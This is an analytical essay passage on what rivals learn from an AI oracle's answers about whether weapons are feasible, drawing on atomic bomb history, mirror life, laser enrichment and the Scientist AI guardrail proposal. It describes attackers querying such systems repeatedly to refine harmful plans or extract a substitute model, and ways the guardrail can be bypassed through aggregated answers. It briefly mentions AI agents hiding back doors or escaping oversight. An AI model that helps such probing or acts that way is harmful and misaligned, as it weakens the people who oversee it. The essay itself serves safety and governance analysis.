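After five one-word answers, the highest possible cost is about 1.4 times the lowest. After four, it would have been just over twice the lowest. By comparison, the physicists of the MAUD committee underestimated the cost of a uranium plant by a factor of more than forty, even though they had a method and did real calculations. Three more questions would narrow the completion date, which could be anywhere from one to 32 years away, to within a factor of about 1.5. Together, the eight answers would give a finance minister most of what governments in 1940 wanted to know about the bomb and couldn't find out.

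An unreliable oracle would give away less. If each answer is right 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all five cost answers are right only about 77% of the time. Asking again wouldn't help if the oracle repeats its mistakes.

*Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) describes a similar weakness in an AI system that gives answers of fixed types instead of free text. An attacker could ask whether a harmful operation is feasible or likely to succeed, and use repeated judgements to compare actions and refine a plan. A rival who overhears one answer learns far less than the attacker who asked the questions, but could learn just as much by stealing the whole list of questions and answers.

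### Why a rival would believe the answer

How convincing an oracle's yes is depends on what people know about its record of correct answers. The bombing of Hiroshima, by contrast, demonstrated that an atomic bomb could be built, so nobody had to trust the United States to believe it.

A rough calculation shows how long that record would have to be. Suppose a rival starts out considering every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely for the oracle. After n correct answers and no mistakes, the chance that the next answer is right is (n + 1)/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. In the earlier example, the commitment threshold was 0.375, and a rival with a prior of 0.2 needed an oracle that was right about 71% of the time, which takes two correct answers. A rival with a prior of 0.01 needs an oracle that is right 98.3% of the time, which takes 59 correct answers in a row.

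The calculation assumes that the oracle earned its record on questions like the one at issue, which it probably couldn't do for new weapons. An oracle can quickly build a record on next week's prices or the results of laboratory experiments. A question about feasibility may take decades to settle, and often only a success will settle it, because a failed attempt doesn't prove a yes wrong. A mistaken no is even harder to catch, because it discourages the attempts that would expose it. If an oracle had agreed with the wartime teams that gave up on the gas centrifuge, the mistake wouldn't have counted against its record until years later.

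The rival must also trust whoever passes the answer on. Any government can claim that its oracle answered yes, to frighten an enemy or make it waste money. Stalin suspected such a trick when the British reports reached him in 1941. A government can make a leaked answer less believable by keeping its oracle's track record secret. A company that sells access to an oracle can hardly keep the record secret, since its customers will want to see it.

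### Possible for whom, and by when

"Possible in principle" is a much weaker claim than "possible for you within five years", and governments act on the second. Ord writes that many scientists were at first unsure whether to pursue the atomic bomb, because isotope separation seemed to need industry on an impractical scale. An oracle that confirmed only the principle would not have resolved that doubt, which was reasonable given that the American programme employed a thousandth of the country's population at its peak.

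A yes may be true for one country and false for another. According to Ord, most of the major powers got hold of uranium fairly easily, but the Soviet Union and Japan were seriously short of it. If an oracle had told the US government in 1942 that it could have a bomb within five years, a Japanese spy who heard this would have learned little about Japan's chances.

But he would have learned that Japan might face an American bomb by 1947. Unlike an answer about what is possible in principle, an answer about what the asker can do comes with a deadline. A rival learns less about its own prospects from the more precise answer, unless its resources are similar to the asker's, but the answer gives it more to fear.

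### Weapons that nobody is trying to build

Several governments had already looked into atomic weapons before the news of Hiroshima showed that one could be built. People can also ask an oracle about things that no one is attempting. These are the things they think least likely to be possible, so a believable yes would change their expectations most.

Nuclear fission itself was once such a thing. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Italy split the uranium nucleus by bombarding it with neutrons, but thought it had made new, heavier elements. Ida Noddack suggested the same year that the nucleus had split, but she had no proof and her paper had little influence. The chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission only in December 1938. From a trustworthy yes in 1935 to "Can a neutron split a uranium nucleus?", physicists would have learned more than they could have from a yes about the bomb in 1940. Leo Szilard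 had already thought of a nuclear chain reaction and would probably have seen what the answer meant. The race for the bomb might have begun three years sooner.

Someone would first have had to ask the oracle about Noddack's idea, and hardly anyone took it seriously enough to do so. A yes to an idea like this is also the hardest answer to believe, as the 59 correct answers in the calculation above suggest. So the danger is greatest when an oracle has an excellent public record and its owner uses it to test ideas that experts dismiss. A leaked yes would reveal both the idea and its feasibility to a rival that had never thought of the weapon.

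### When the answer is no

Even a no can save a rival from pursuing a design that won't work. For two years the American bomb programme considered only a uranium bomb that used slow neutrons. Such a bomb would have fizzled, because the heat of the reaction would have driven the uranium apart too early. According to Ord, the Americans learned of the problem, and of its solution with fast neutrons, from the British. If an oracle had answered no to "Would a slow-neutron bomb work?", they would have learned of the problem but not the solution. They might then have looked for another design, or they might have concluded that no uranium bomb was possible.

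An oracle's noes can reveal a yes that its owner is guarding. If a team has four ideas and knows that exactly one of them works, noes to the other three identify it as surely as the British hint identified Carayol's idea.

A public answer of "no" can also do some good. If the British and American governments had fully trusted an oracle that answered "no" to "Can Germany build an atomic bomb by 1945?", they would have lost their most urgent reason to build their own. They might have found other reasons later, and a wrong answer could have been disastrous.

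### What the asker does next

A secret answer can still have visible consequences. Suppose a government that has heard a yes opens a large new laboratory 80% of the time, and one that has heard a no does so 10% of the time for unrelated reasons. A new laboratory is then eight times as likely after a yes as after a no. A rival that knows these rates and starts with a 0.2 probability of feasibility should raise its estimate to 0.67 if it sees a laboratory go up, far above the threshold of 0.375. If no laboratory appears, it should lower its estimate to about 0.05.

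To keep this rival below its threshold, the government would also have to open laboratories after more than a third of the oracle's "no" answers, which would be expensive. It could instead choose not to act on the "yes" answers, but then it would have had little reason to consult the oracle.

These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much outsiders can infer from an organisation's hiring and spending. Names missing from the journals alerted Soviet scientists during the war, but no crash programme followed. A large order for very pure graphite suggests a reactor, whereas a company that hires twenty mathematicians could be doing almost anything. A government that acts on a yes using computers it already owns may reveal nothing.

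An observer also can't easily tell why the government asked. It might want the weapon or a defense against one. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises the case of an AI whose advice gives an apparent defender enough information to sabotage an attacker. A nervous rival will probably assume the worse motive.

### Rivals with oracles of their own

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* also questions whether an oracle could be isolated and the only one of its kind. If several governments have oracles, a leaked answer saves a rival little more than the effort of asking its own, so the valuable secret is which question to ask.

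Suppose there are 10,000 conceivable weapons worth asking about, only one of them is both feasible and important, and a rival can ask its own oracle 100 questions a month. If the rival asks about them in random order, it will take a little over four years on average to reach the right one. If the question about that weapon leaks, the rival can ask it the same day. Gidney made a similar point about quantum circuits.

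Two rivals might even use the same oracle through a company that sells access to both, and each would have to trust the company with its questions. Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI over what happened to his session records shows how hard such matters can be to settle afterwards. An owner that lets outsiders question its oracle may also lose the advantage of having one. *Hidden Risks of Jev* warns that someone could submit many examples, collect the answers and use them to train a substitute for the same task.

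A rival with strong AI may also find a method sooner after a yes, as OpenAI's 88-hour search for a proof suggests. But the same speed could make the yes less valuable. In the earlier model of when to give up, a project with even odds of feasibility and a success rate of 0.25 a year missed a quarter of feasible goals. Suppose AI raises the success rate to 2.5 a year at the same running cost. If the goal is feasible, success now takes about five months on average. The project continues until the estimated probability of feasibility falls to 0.02, and it misses only 2% of feasible goals. A yes would then add almost nothing, because the rival would soon find out without it.

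But a rival with a prior of 0.01 is already below the 0.02 threshold and never starts. After a trustworthy yes, this rival could turn an idea it had dismissed into a working result within months. Strong AI therefore makes a yes matter less for goals that people already take seriously, but leaves less time to prepare after a yes about a goal they don't take seriously. This applies to work that is mostly thinking or computing, not to physical construction such as building an enrichment plant.

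### What the Scientist AI proposal covers

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed current plan for an AI that only answers questions. The proposed system, called "Scientist AI", forms theories to explain what it observes and uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. It is designed to have no goals of its own and no memory from one question to the next.

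They recognise that people could misuse such a system to design biological weapons, improve explosives or write propaganda. In those examples the system supplies the method or the text. They propose a guardrail that estimates the risk posed by a question or an answer and withholds the answer if the risk is too high. The system itself would make this estimate, and a second copy of the system could check whether revealing an answer would do harm.

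They also want the system to help scientists find out whether anyone can build an assuredly safe superintelligent agent, or whether there are fundamental reasons why nobody can. They would trust a Scientist AI with this question more than they would trust an AI agent, which might propose code with a hidden back door. Yet a yes could encourage companies that had held back because they doubted that safety was achievable, without showing them how to achieve it.

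In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It argues that under certain assumptions their training method is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through hidden goals. Its examples of harm are an escape from human oversight, a concentration of resources or influence, and a chatbot that damages its users' mental health. The paper excludes harm by people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor, as does *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from LawZero, Bengio's non-profit organisation. A rival that acts on an overheard answer isn't misusing the predictor, because the rival has never used it.

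The guardrail could still cover feasibility answers if its designers chose to count the spread of a weapon as a harm. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of the harm (the logarithm of its odds) by at least a set limit. Suppose the chance that another country builds the weapon within ten years is 5% if the system stays silent and 15% if it says the weapon can be built. The difference in log-odds is about 1.2, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would block that answer.

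Withholding the answer may be no safer, though. If the system says when a weapon is impossible but doesn't answer when one is feasible, rivals will learn to read silence as a yes. The chance is then about 15% whether or not the system answers, so the guardrail releases the answer. Bengio and colleagues say that their method assumes withholding is the cautious choice, and that cases where silence carries risk need a separate analysis.

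Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that individually acceptable answers could add up to a larger effect. Five answers about cost might each raise the log-odds by 0.3, which is under the limit of 0.5, but together they would raise the log-odds by 1.5 and the chance from 5% to about 19%. The guardrail could detect the pattern only if it had a record of the earlier questions, and Bengio and colleagues treat that record as optional.

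Two of the design's strengths could make a leaked answer more useful to a rival. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that people can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, and that it may withhold knowledge but won't lie. If he is right, its yes would be almost as convincing as a demonstration. The system can also list the statements its answer relies on, so people can check its reasoning for hidden purposes. A good explanation of why a weapon would work may contain much of the method.

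### When engineering is the real barrier

A sceptic could reply that governments already suspect most of what is feasible, and that the obstacle is engineering. The history of the atomic bomb supports this view. All five major powers in the Second World War attempted to build one before anyone had proof that it would work. Japan had about 100 researchers on the problem by the end of 1941. Only the United States, with its enormous industrial effort, finished before the war ended.

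Physicists hardly needed an oracle for the main idea either. Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had each thought of a neutron chain reaction by 1934. After news of fission came out in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and J. Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week, by Ord's account. Szilard tried to keep the others quiet, but Joliot-Curie's team published two articles in *Nature* that spring. On 29 April the *New York Times* reported that large fission explosions might be possible, and German officials held a secret meeting on fission the same day. An oracle that confirmed in May that such explosions were possible would have added very little.

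The sceptic is most likely to be right when the underlying science is public, when competent people have already thought about the application, and when the builder needs scarce materials or large factories. All three conditions held for any other country building an atomic bomb after 1945, which helps explain why the news of Hiroshima led to so few new nuclear powers.

The argument is weaker when an attempt takes few resources, as with Google's circuits, because a government or a company then needs very little engineering to get the result. It is also weaker when experts have considered an idea and wrongly rejected it, as the wartime teams did with the centrifuge.

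Nobody can say how often governments overlook something feasible. Somebody eventually built the bomb, so historians can find the people who had suspected it was possible, but a workable weapon that nobody has thought of leaves no such record.

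## Ways to handle questions about feasibility

Nobody can say how often governments overlook something feasible, so an oracle's owner has to decide how to handle a question before knowing whether the answer would surprise anyone. The owner can choose not to ask the question, ask a safer one, or ask the original question and control who hears the answer, when, and how much they learn from it.

| Option | What a rival learns if it works | What defenders learn | How it can fail |
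|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the question unasked | Nothing | Nothing | Somebody else asks |
| Ask for a defence that works either way | That somebody is worried | What to build | No such defence exists, or nobody will pay for it |
| Tell only a few people | Nothing | Only what those few can use | One of them talks, or their actions give the answer away |
| Add noise to the answer | Too little to act on | Usually too little as well | The rival collects several answers |
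| Delay release | Nothing until the release | The ones who hear early can prepare | A rival finds the answer before the defence is ready |
| Confirm existence and withhold the method | That it can be done | That they should prepare | Rivals work out the method |
| Publish openly | Whatever the owner publishes | The same | Rivals act on it faster than defenders do |

### Leaving the question unasked

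An owner who doesn't ask gives up whatever the answer would have been worth. In the earlier example, a perfect answer was worth 10 units to a government with a prior of 0.2. Suppose a rival has the same prior, has an even chance of hearing the answer, and would start a programme after a yes. Asking then has a one in ten chance of provoking the rival, so it is worthwhile unless the rival's programme would do the owner more than 100 units of harm, which is the full value of the weapon.

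Asking is less worthwhile if the owner is already nearly certain and the rival is not. At a prior of 0.9, the answer is worth only 3 units to the owner, and the chance of provoking the rival rises to 45%, so seven units of harm are now enough to make asking a mistake. A government in this position gains little from confirmation, and a leaked answer would reveal a lot to its rival.

But one owner's restraint doesn't stop another from asking. The 1952 proposal to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test faced the same problem, because American officials had to allow for the possibility that Soviet scientists were just as far along. Silence also keeps defenders, as well as rivals, from learning what can be done.

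### Asking for a defence instead

A government that only wants protection may not need to know whether the weapon is feasible. Suppose a defence costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, and someone is certain to use the weapon if it can exist. The defence is worth buying if the probability that the weapon is feasible is above 0.1. A government that puts this probability at 0.2 can buy the defence without asking an oracle about the weapon, while one that puts it at 0.05 would first need to be persuaded that the weapon is more likely to be feasible.

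Post-quantum cryptography, which resists attack by quantum computers, is a defence of this kind. An oracle that recommended a good version of it would reveal nothing about how soon anyone could build a code-breaking machine. According to Babbush and Neven, Google has been working on the switch to post-quantum cryptography since 2016, long before it found its more efficient attack, and has set itself a deadline of 2029.

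Yet Google still thought others needed news about feasibility to make them hurry. Babbush and Neven estimated that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous figure, and used this to argue that owners of cryptocurrencies should start changing their systems. Even when everybody can adopt a defence in advance, people may not do so until somebody shows that the threat is real.

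The wording of a defensive question can also reveal information. An eavesdropper would learn little from "How do we protect our payment system?", but would learn from "How would we find a uranium enrichment plant inside a warehouse?" that somebody thinks such a plant might fit in one.

### Telling only a few people

Poste and Gillum (2023) discuss researchers who published a way to hack the negative air pressure systems used in laboratories and hospitals, and a way to counteract the hack. Poste and Gillum doubt that operators would apply the fix before somebody exploited the weakness. They suggest that the researchers could have gone privately to people able to deal with it. That is sensible advice when those people are few and easy to find.

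A secret gets harder to keep as more people know it. If each person who knows an answer has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking it, the chance of a leak within ten years is 39% with five people and 87% with twenty. A government that acts on the answer needs engineers and budget officials, so more people learn it just as it becomes useful. Even if nobody leaks it, a rival may guess the answer from what the government does.

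### Adding noise to the answer

The owner could also have the oracle give wrong answers at random some of the time. The idea comes from randomised response, a survey method that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for asking people about things they would rather hide, such as cheating on their taxes. Each person spins a pointer that the interviewer can't see. It stops at "I have cheated" with a probability of, say, 0.7, and otherwise at "I have never cheated". The person then says only whether that statement is true.

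If 20% of people have cheated, about 38% will answer yes: 70% of the cheaters and 30% of everyone else. A researcher who knows how the pointer works can work back from 38% to 20%. With 1,000 people, the typical error is about four percentage points, compared with a little over one if everybody answered a direct question honestly. But a yes from any one person only raises the probability that they cheated from 20% to 37%.

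Warner's method works because the researcher wants a total, while each person wants to hide their own answer. An oracle's owner, however, usually wants the individual answer. The table shows what happens when the owner and the rival both have a prior of 0.2 and a commitment threshold of 0.375.

| How often the oracle is right | Belief after a yes | Does a rival who hears a yes go in? | Value of the answer to the owner |
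|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.37 | No | 0 |
| 80% | 0.50 | Yes | 3.2 |
| 95% | 0.83 | Yes | 8.3 |
| 100% | 1 | Yes | 10 |

If accuracy is below the 71% needed to bring this rival in, the owner wouldn't act on a yes either, so the owner has learned nothing useful.

Noise is more useful when the people who need the answer require less convincing than the rival does. If the owner values the weapon at 125 instead of 100, its threshold is 0.3. A yes from the 70% oracle then justifies the weapon for the owner but not for the rival, though the answer is worth only 2.6 to the owner, compared with 14 for a perfect one. Noise can help defenders even more, because a moderately reliable warning may be enough to justify a cheap defence. Suppose they and the rival both put feasibility at 0.05. A yes from an oracle that is right 80% of the time raises this to 0.17, which is enough to justify the defence in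 the earlier example but far too little to justify the weapon.

All of this fails if the rival hears several answers with independent errors. Two yeses from the 70% oracle raise the rival's belief from 0.2 to 0.58.

An oracle's owner could toss a coin in private to decide whether to ask "Can it be built?" or "Is it impossible to build?" Somebody who overheard only the word "yes" would learn nothing from it, while the owner, knowing which question they had asked, would still get the full answer. This is a simple form of encryption. It protects the answer on its way to the owner, but the owner can still reveal it through what they say or do next.

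### Waiting, or confirming without explaining

Computer security specialists have argued for years over whether to publish the weaknesses they find. Babbush and Neven describe the usual compromise, which is to tell the people responsible for the system first and publish after they have had time to repair it. Some research groups, including Google's Project Zero, set strict deadlines. An international standard also covers such disclosure.

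A delay helps only if the repair takes less time than the secret is likely to last. If outsiders would find the same thing at a constant rate of 0.2 a year, a secret has a 95% chance of surviving a three-month repair but only a 37% chance of surviving a five-year one. Gidney doubted that the traditional arrangements could cope with quantum attacks, because so many systems would need changing.

The release can also depend on a condition instead of a date. The World's *Publishing data on new disease strains draws concern of intelligence analysts* (2016) describes scientists in California who found a new strain of the bacterium that causes botulism. They announced the discovery but withheld the strain's genetic sequence because nobody had an antidote to its toxin. An antidote would remove their reason for withholding the sequence.

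They also confirmed existence without giving the details, as Google later did with its zero-knowledge proofs. This makes sense when the details are the dangerous part, but it offers no protection when rivals lack only the assurance that the thing can be done, because the confirmation gives them that assurance. A cryptographic proof would make matters worse by removing their doubts about the source.

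### The warning about mirror life

Secrecy hinders defenders, who can't prepare for something they believe to be impossible. In December 2024, 38 scientists decided that this drawback was too serious and publicly warned about something dangerous that nobody had yet built.

Many of the molecules in living things have a handedness, like a left or right glove. A mirror bacterium would have the mirror image of every such molecule. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as many of the natural enemies that keep bacteria in check. They could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of species. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances.

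Asking for a defence against mirror organisms instead was hardly an option. Adamala and colleagues thought countermeasures were very unlikely to be enough, because nobody could deploy them across the whole living world. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that the danger was not real, and that funders should refuse to support attempts to create them.

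*Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* concedes that its release "inevitably draws attention to a potentially destructive scientific development", but gives two reasons for publishing anyway. First, well-meaning scientists had long hoped to create mirror life and would probably succeed eventually if nobody objected. Second, success within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, so a reckless group could hardly manage it without help from scientists and funders who didn't know the risks. A warning would cut off that help while telling the group very little it could use.

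This warning not only said that the thing could be done but also gave a rough date and cost, and it tried to change what people wanted. In the threshold model, suppose a laboratory's belief in feasibility rises from 0.2 to 0.8, while the value it places on success falls from 100 to 40. Its expected gain is still negative, at about −4, so it does not try. The same warning could have the opposite effect on somebody who wanted to do as much harm as possible.

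In 2025, two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in signing a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. The US National Academies began an independent study, and the scientists planned further conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore.

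By 2026 the discussion had moved towards formal rules. RAND published a strategy for preventing mirror life. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, the strategy recommends that the United States work with other scientific powers, especially China, and calls secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing" because the materials and skills are spread around the world. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, on kz24.news, reports a warning from the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers in 2026 and a conference in Singapore that September. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that scientists agree on which advances would bring mirror life close and set limits around them. Such a list would help regulators, but a would-be builder could also learn something about the route from it.

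The halt is encouraging, but it was an easy case. Several of the scientists who gave the warning had themselves hoped to make mirror life, so the halt partly reflected their own change of mind. Nobody was close to succeeding, so they gave up little by stopping. They also couldn't have known about secret work. Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts* quotes Ting Zhu, a biochemist in Hangzhou who works on mirror-image systems. He supported the caution but didn't think anyone could make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future.

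It is harder to tell whether the attention did any harm. According to RAND's strategy, some people may pursue mirror life because they reject the warnings, think they can control the risks, or imagine a weapon they could control. They might never have thought about it without the publicity. But Adamala and colleagues weren't the first to discuss the danger, so silence would not have kept the idea secret. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, biosecurity specialists disagreed more generally about how much talk of biological threats inspires attackers, and about whether their field is too cautious about such talk or not cautious enough.

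### A petition about laser enrichment

Scientists have also tried to make a government agency weigh the hazard. In November 2010 the American Physical Society, an organisation of research physicists, petitioned the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants. The proposed rule, set out in the Commission's *Francis Slakey on Behalf of the American Physical Society* (2010), would require anyone applying to build a plant to enrich uranium or reprocess nuclear fuel to assess the risk of proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries.

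Global Laser Enrichment wanted to build the first commercial plant to enrich uranium with lasers, in Wilmington, North Carolina. Francis Slakey, who filed a petition for the American Physical Society (APS), said the process was up to 16 times as efficient as centrifuges but would save an American household at most $1.85 a month on electricity. Physics Today's *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* (2012) reports his figures and the society's main worry, that an efficient plant could be small enough to hide.

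The petition also argued that commercial success might itself interest countries that wanted a bomb. Sixteen commenters agreed. One argued that feasibility was what counted, whether or not the process made money, and another that the company's test equipment would already clearly signal that the technology worked. The watchdog group POGO and other supporters added that a 1999 federal assessment had acknowledged that commercialising such technology could encourage proliferators.

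The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the Wilmington plant in September 2012 and rejected the petition in June 2013. In *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013), it replied that whether a licence might show a technology to be feasible "is not a consideration in the NRC licensing process". It said that companies lacked the intelligence information needed to assess proliferation risks, and that this was the responsibility of the State Department and other agencies. It also doubted that an American licence would lead other countries to develop the process, since that depended on their political will, expertise, money and treaty obligations.

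The point about companies was fair. According to James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the plant's backers had commissioned an outside review that was seven pages long, including three pages of reviewers' biographies. But the Commission's reply meant that nobody had to consider feasibility again during licensing. The Commission relied on a government assessment from 1999, when the United States was arranging to import the technology from Australia.

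Acton expected other states to try to replicate the process even if no information leaked. Nobody has built a working plant yet, so the case can't show whether one would encourage them. Nuclear Regulatory Commission records show that the company gave up its licence in January 2021 when its ownership changed. WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026) reports that the company demonstrated the process on a larger scale in 2025 and received a new licence on 30 November 2026, for a $1.76 billion plant in Kentucky. The company hopes to start production by 2030, but Fakti.bg's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant* reports that it hasn't yet made a final investment decision. Sixteen years after the petition, a rival would learn more about feasibility from the 2025 demonstration than from either licence.

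Licensing was therefore a late stage to raise the matter, and an oracle's questions would need to be reviewed before anyone asked them. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that starts early enough. Reviewers at RAND would score the probability and impact of a project's possible harm before, during and after the research, and could let the project proceed, limit what it publishes or stop it. But the procedure focuses on information that somebody could misuse with little or no modification. A bare "yes" contains nothing to misuse in that way, so reviewers might well let it through unless they also asked whom it would encourage.

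### Facts that should decide

An example shows how much the remaining engineering matters. Suppose an oracle says today that a new weapon can be built. A rival would start building it at once if it heard the answer, and in four years if it didn't. Defenders need six years to build a defence after they learn of the threat, and if nobody tells them, they learn of it when the weapon appears. The table shows how long they would be without a defence once the weapon exists.

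| What the owner does | If the weapon takes 10 years to build | If it takes 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 6 years | 6 years |
| Tells only defenders, without a leak | 0 | 1 year |
| Publishes | 0 | 5 years |

When the weapon takes ten years to build, publishing protects people as well as a perfectly kept secret would, even though the weapon arrives four years sooner. When it takes one year, publishing is much worse than telling defenders in private. But if a cryptocurrency has millions of owners, they can't be told in private, and the choice is between publishing and silence.

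The value of withholding an answer about feasibility depends on what the rival already believes. If the rival already thinks the weapon is feasible and has started work, publishing the answer doesn't speed up the weapon's development, and withholding it only hurts defenders. Secrecy is most useful when the rival is sceptical and could act quickly once convinced.

The expected lead time sets a limit on what secrecy can achieve. If rivals would match the first builder within months regardless of any announcement, the owner gains only those months by hiding the answer. If they would need many years, keeping the answer secret could delay them considerably, but publishing it would also leave time for agreements like those scientists are seeking on mirror life.

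None of this helps if defenders would ignore the answer. In the example, publishing the answer to people who do nothing only brings the weapon four years closer. Before asking the oracle, an owner can ask the people responsible for a defence what they would do if the answer were yes, though this may reveal the question the owner is considering. Cryptographers, for example, could replace vulnerable systems, and funders of biology could refuse grants. If nobody can name such a step, the owner would do better to ask the oracle for a defence or not ask the question at all.
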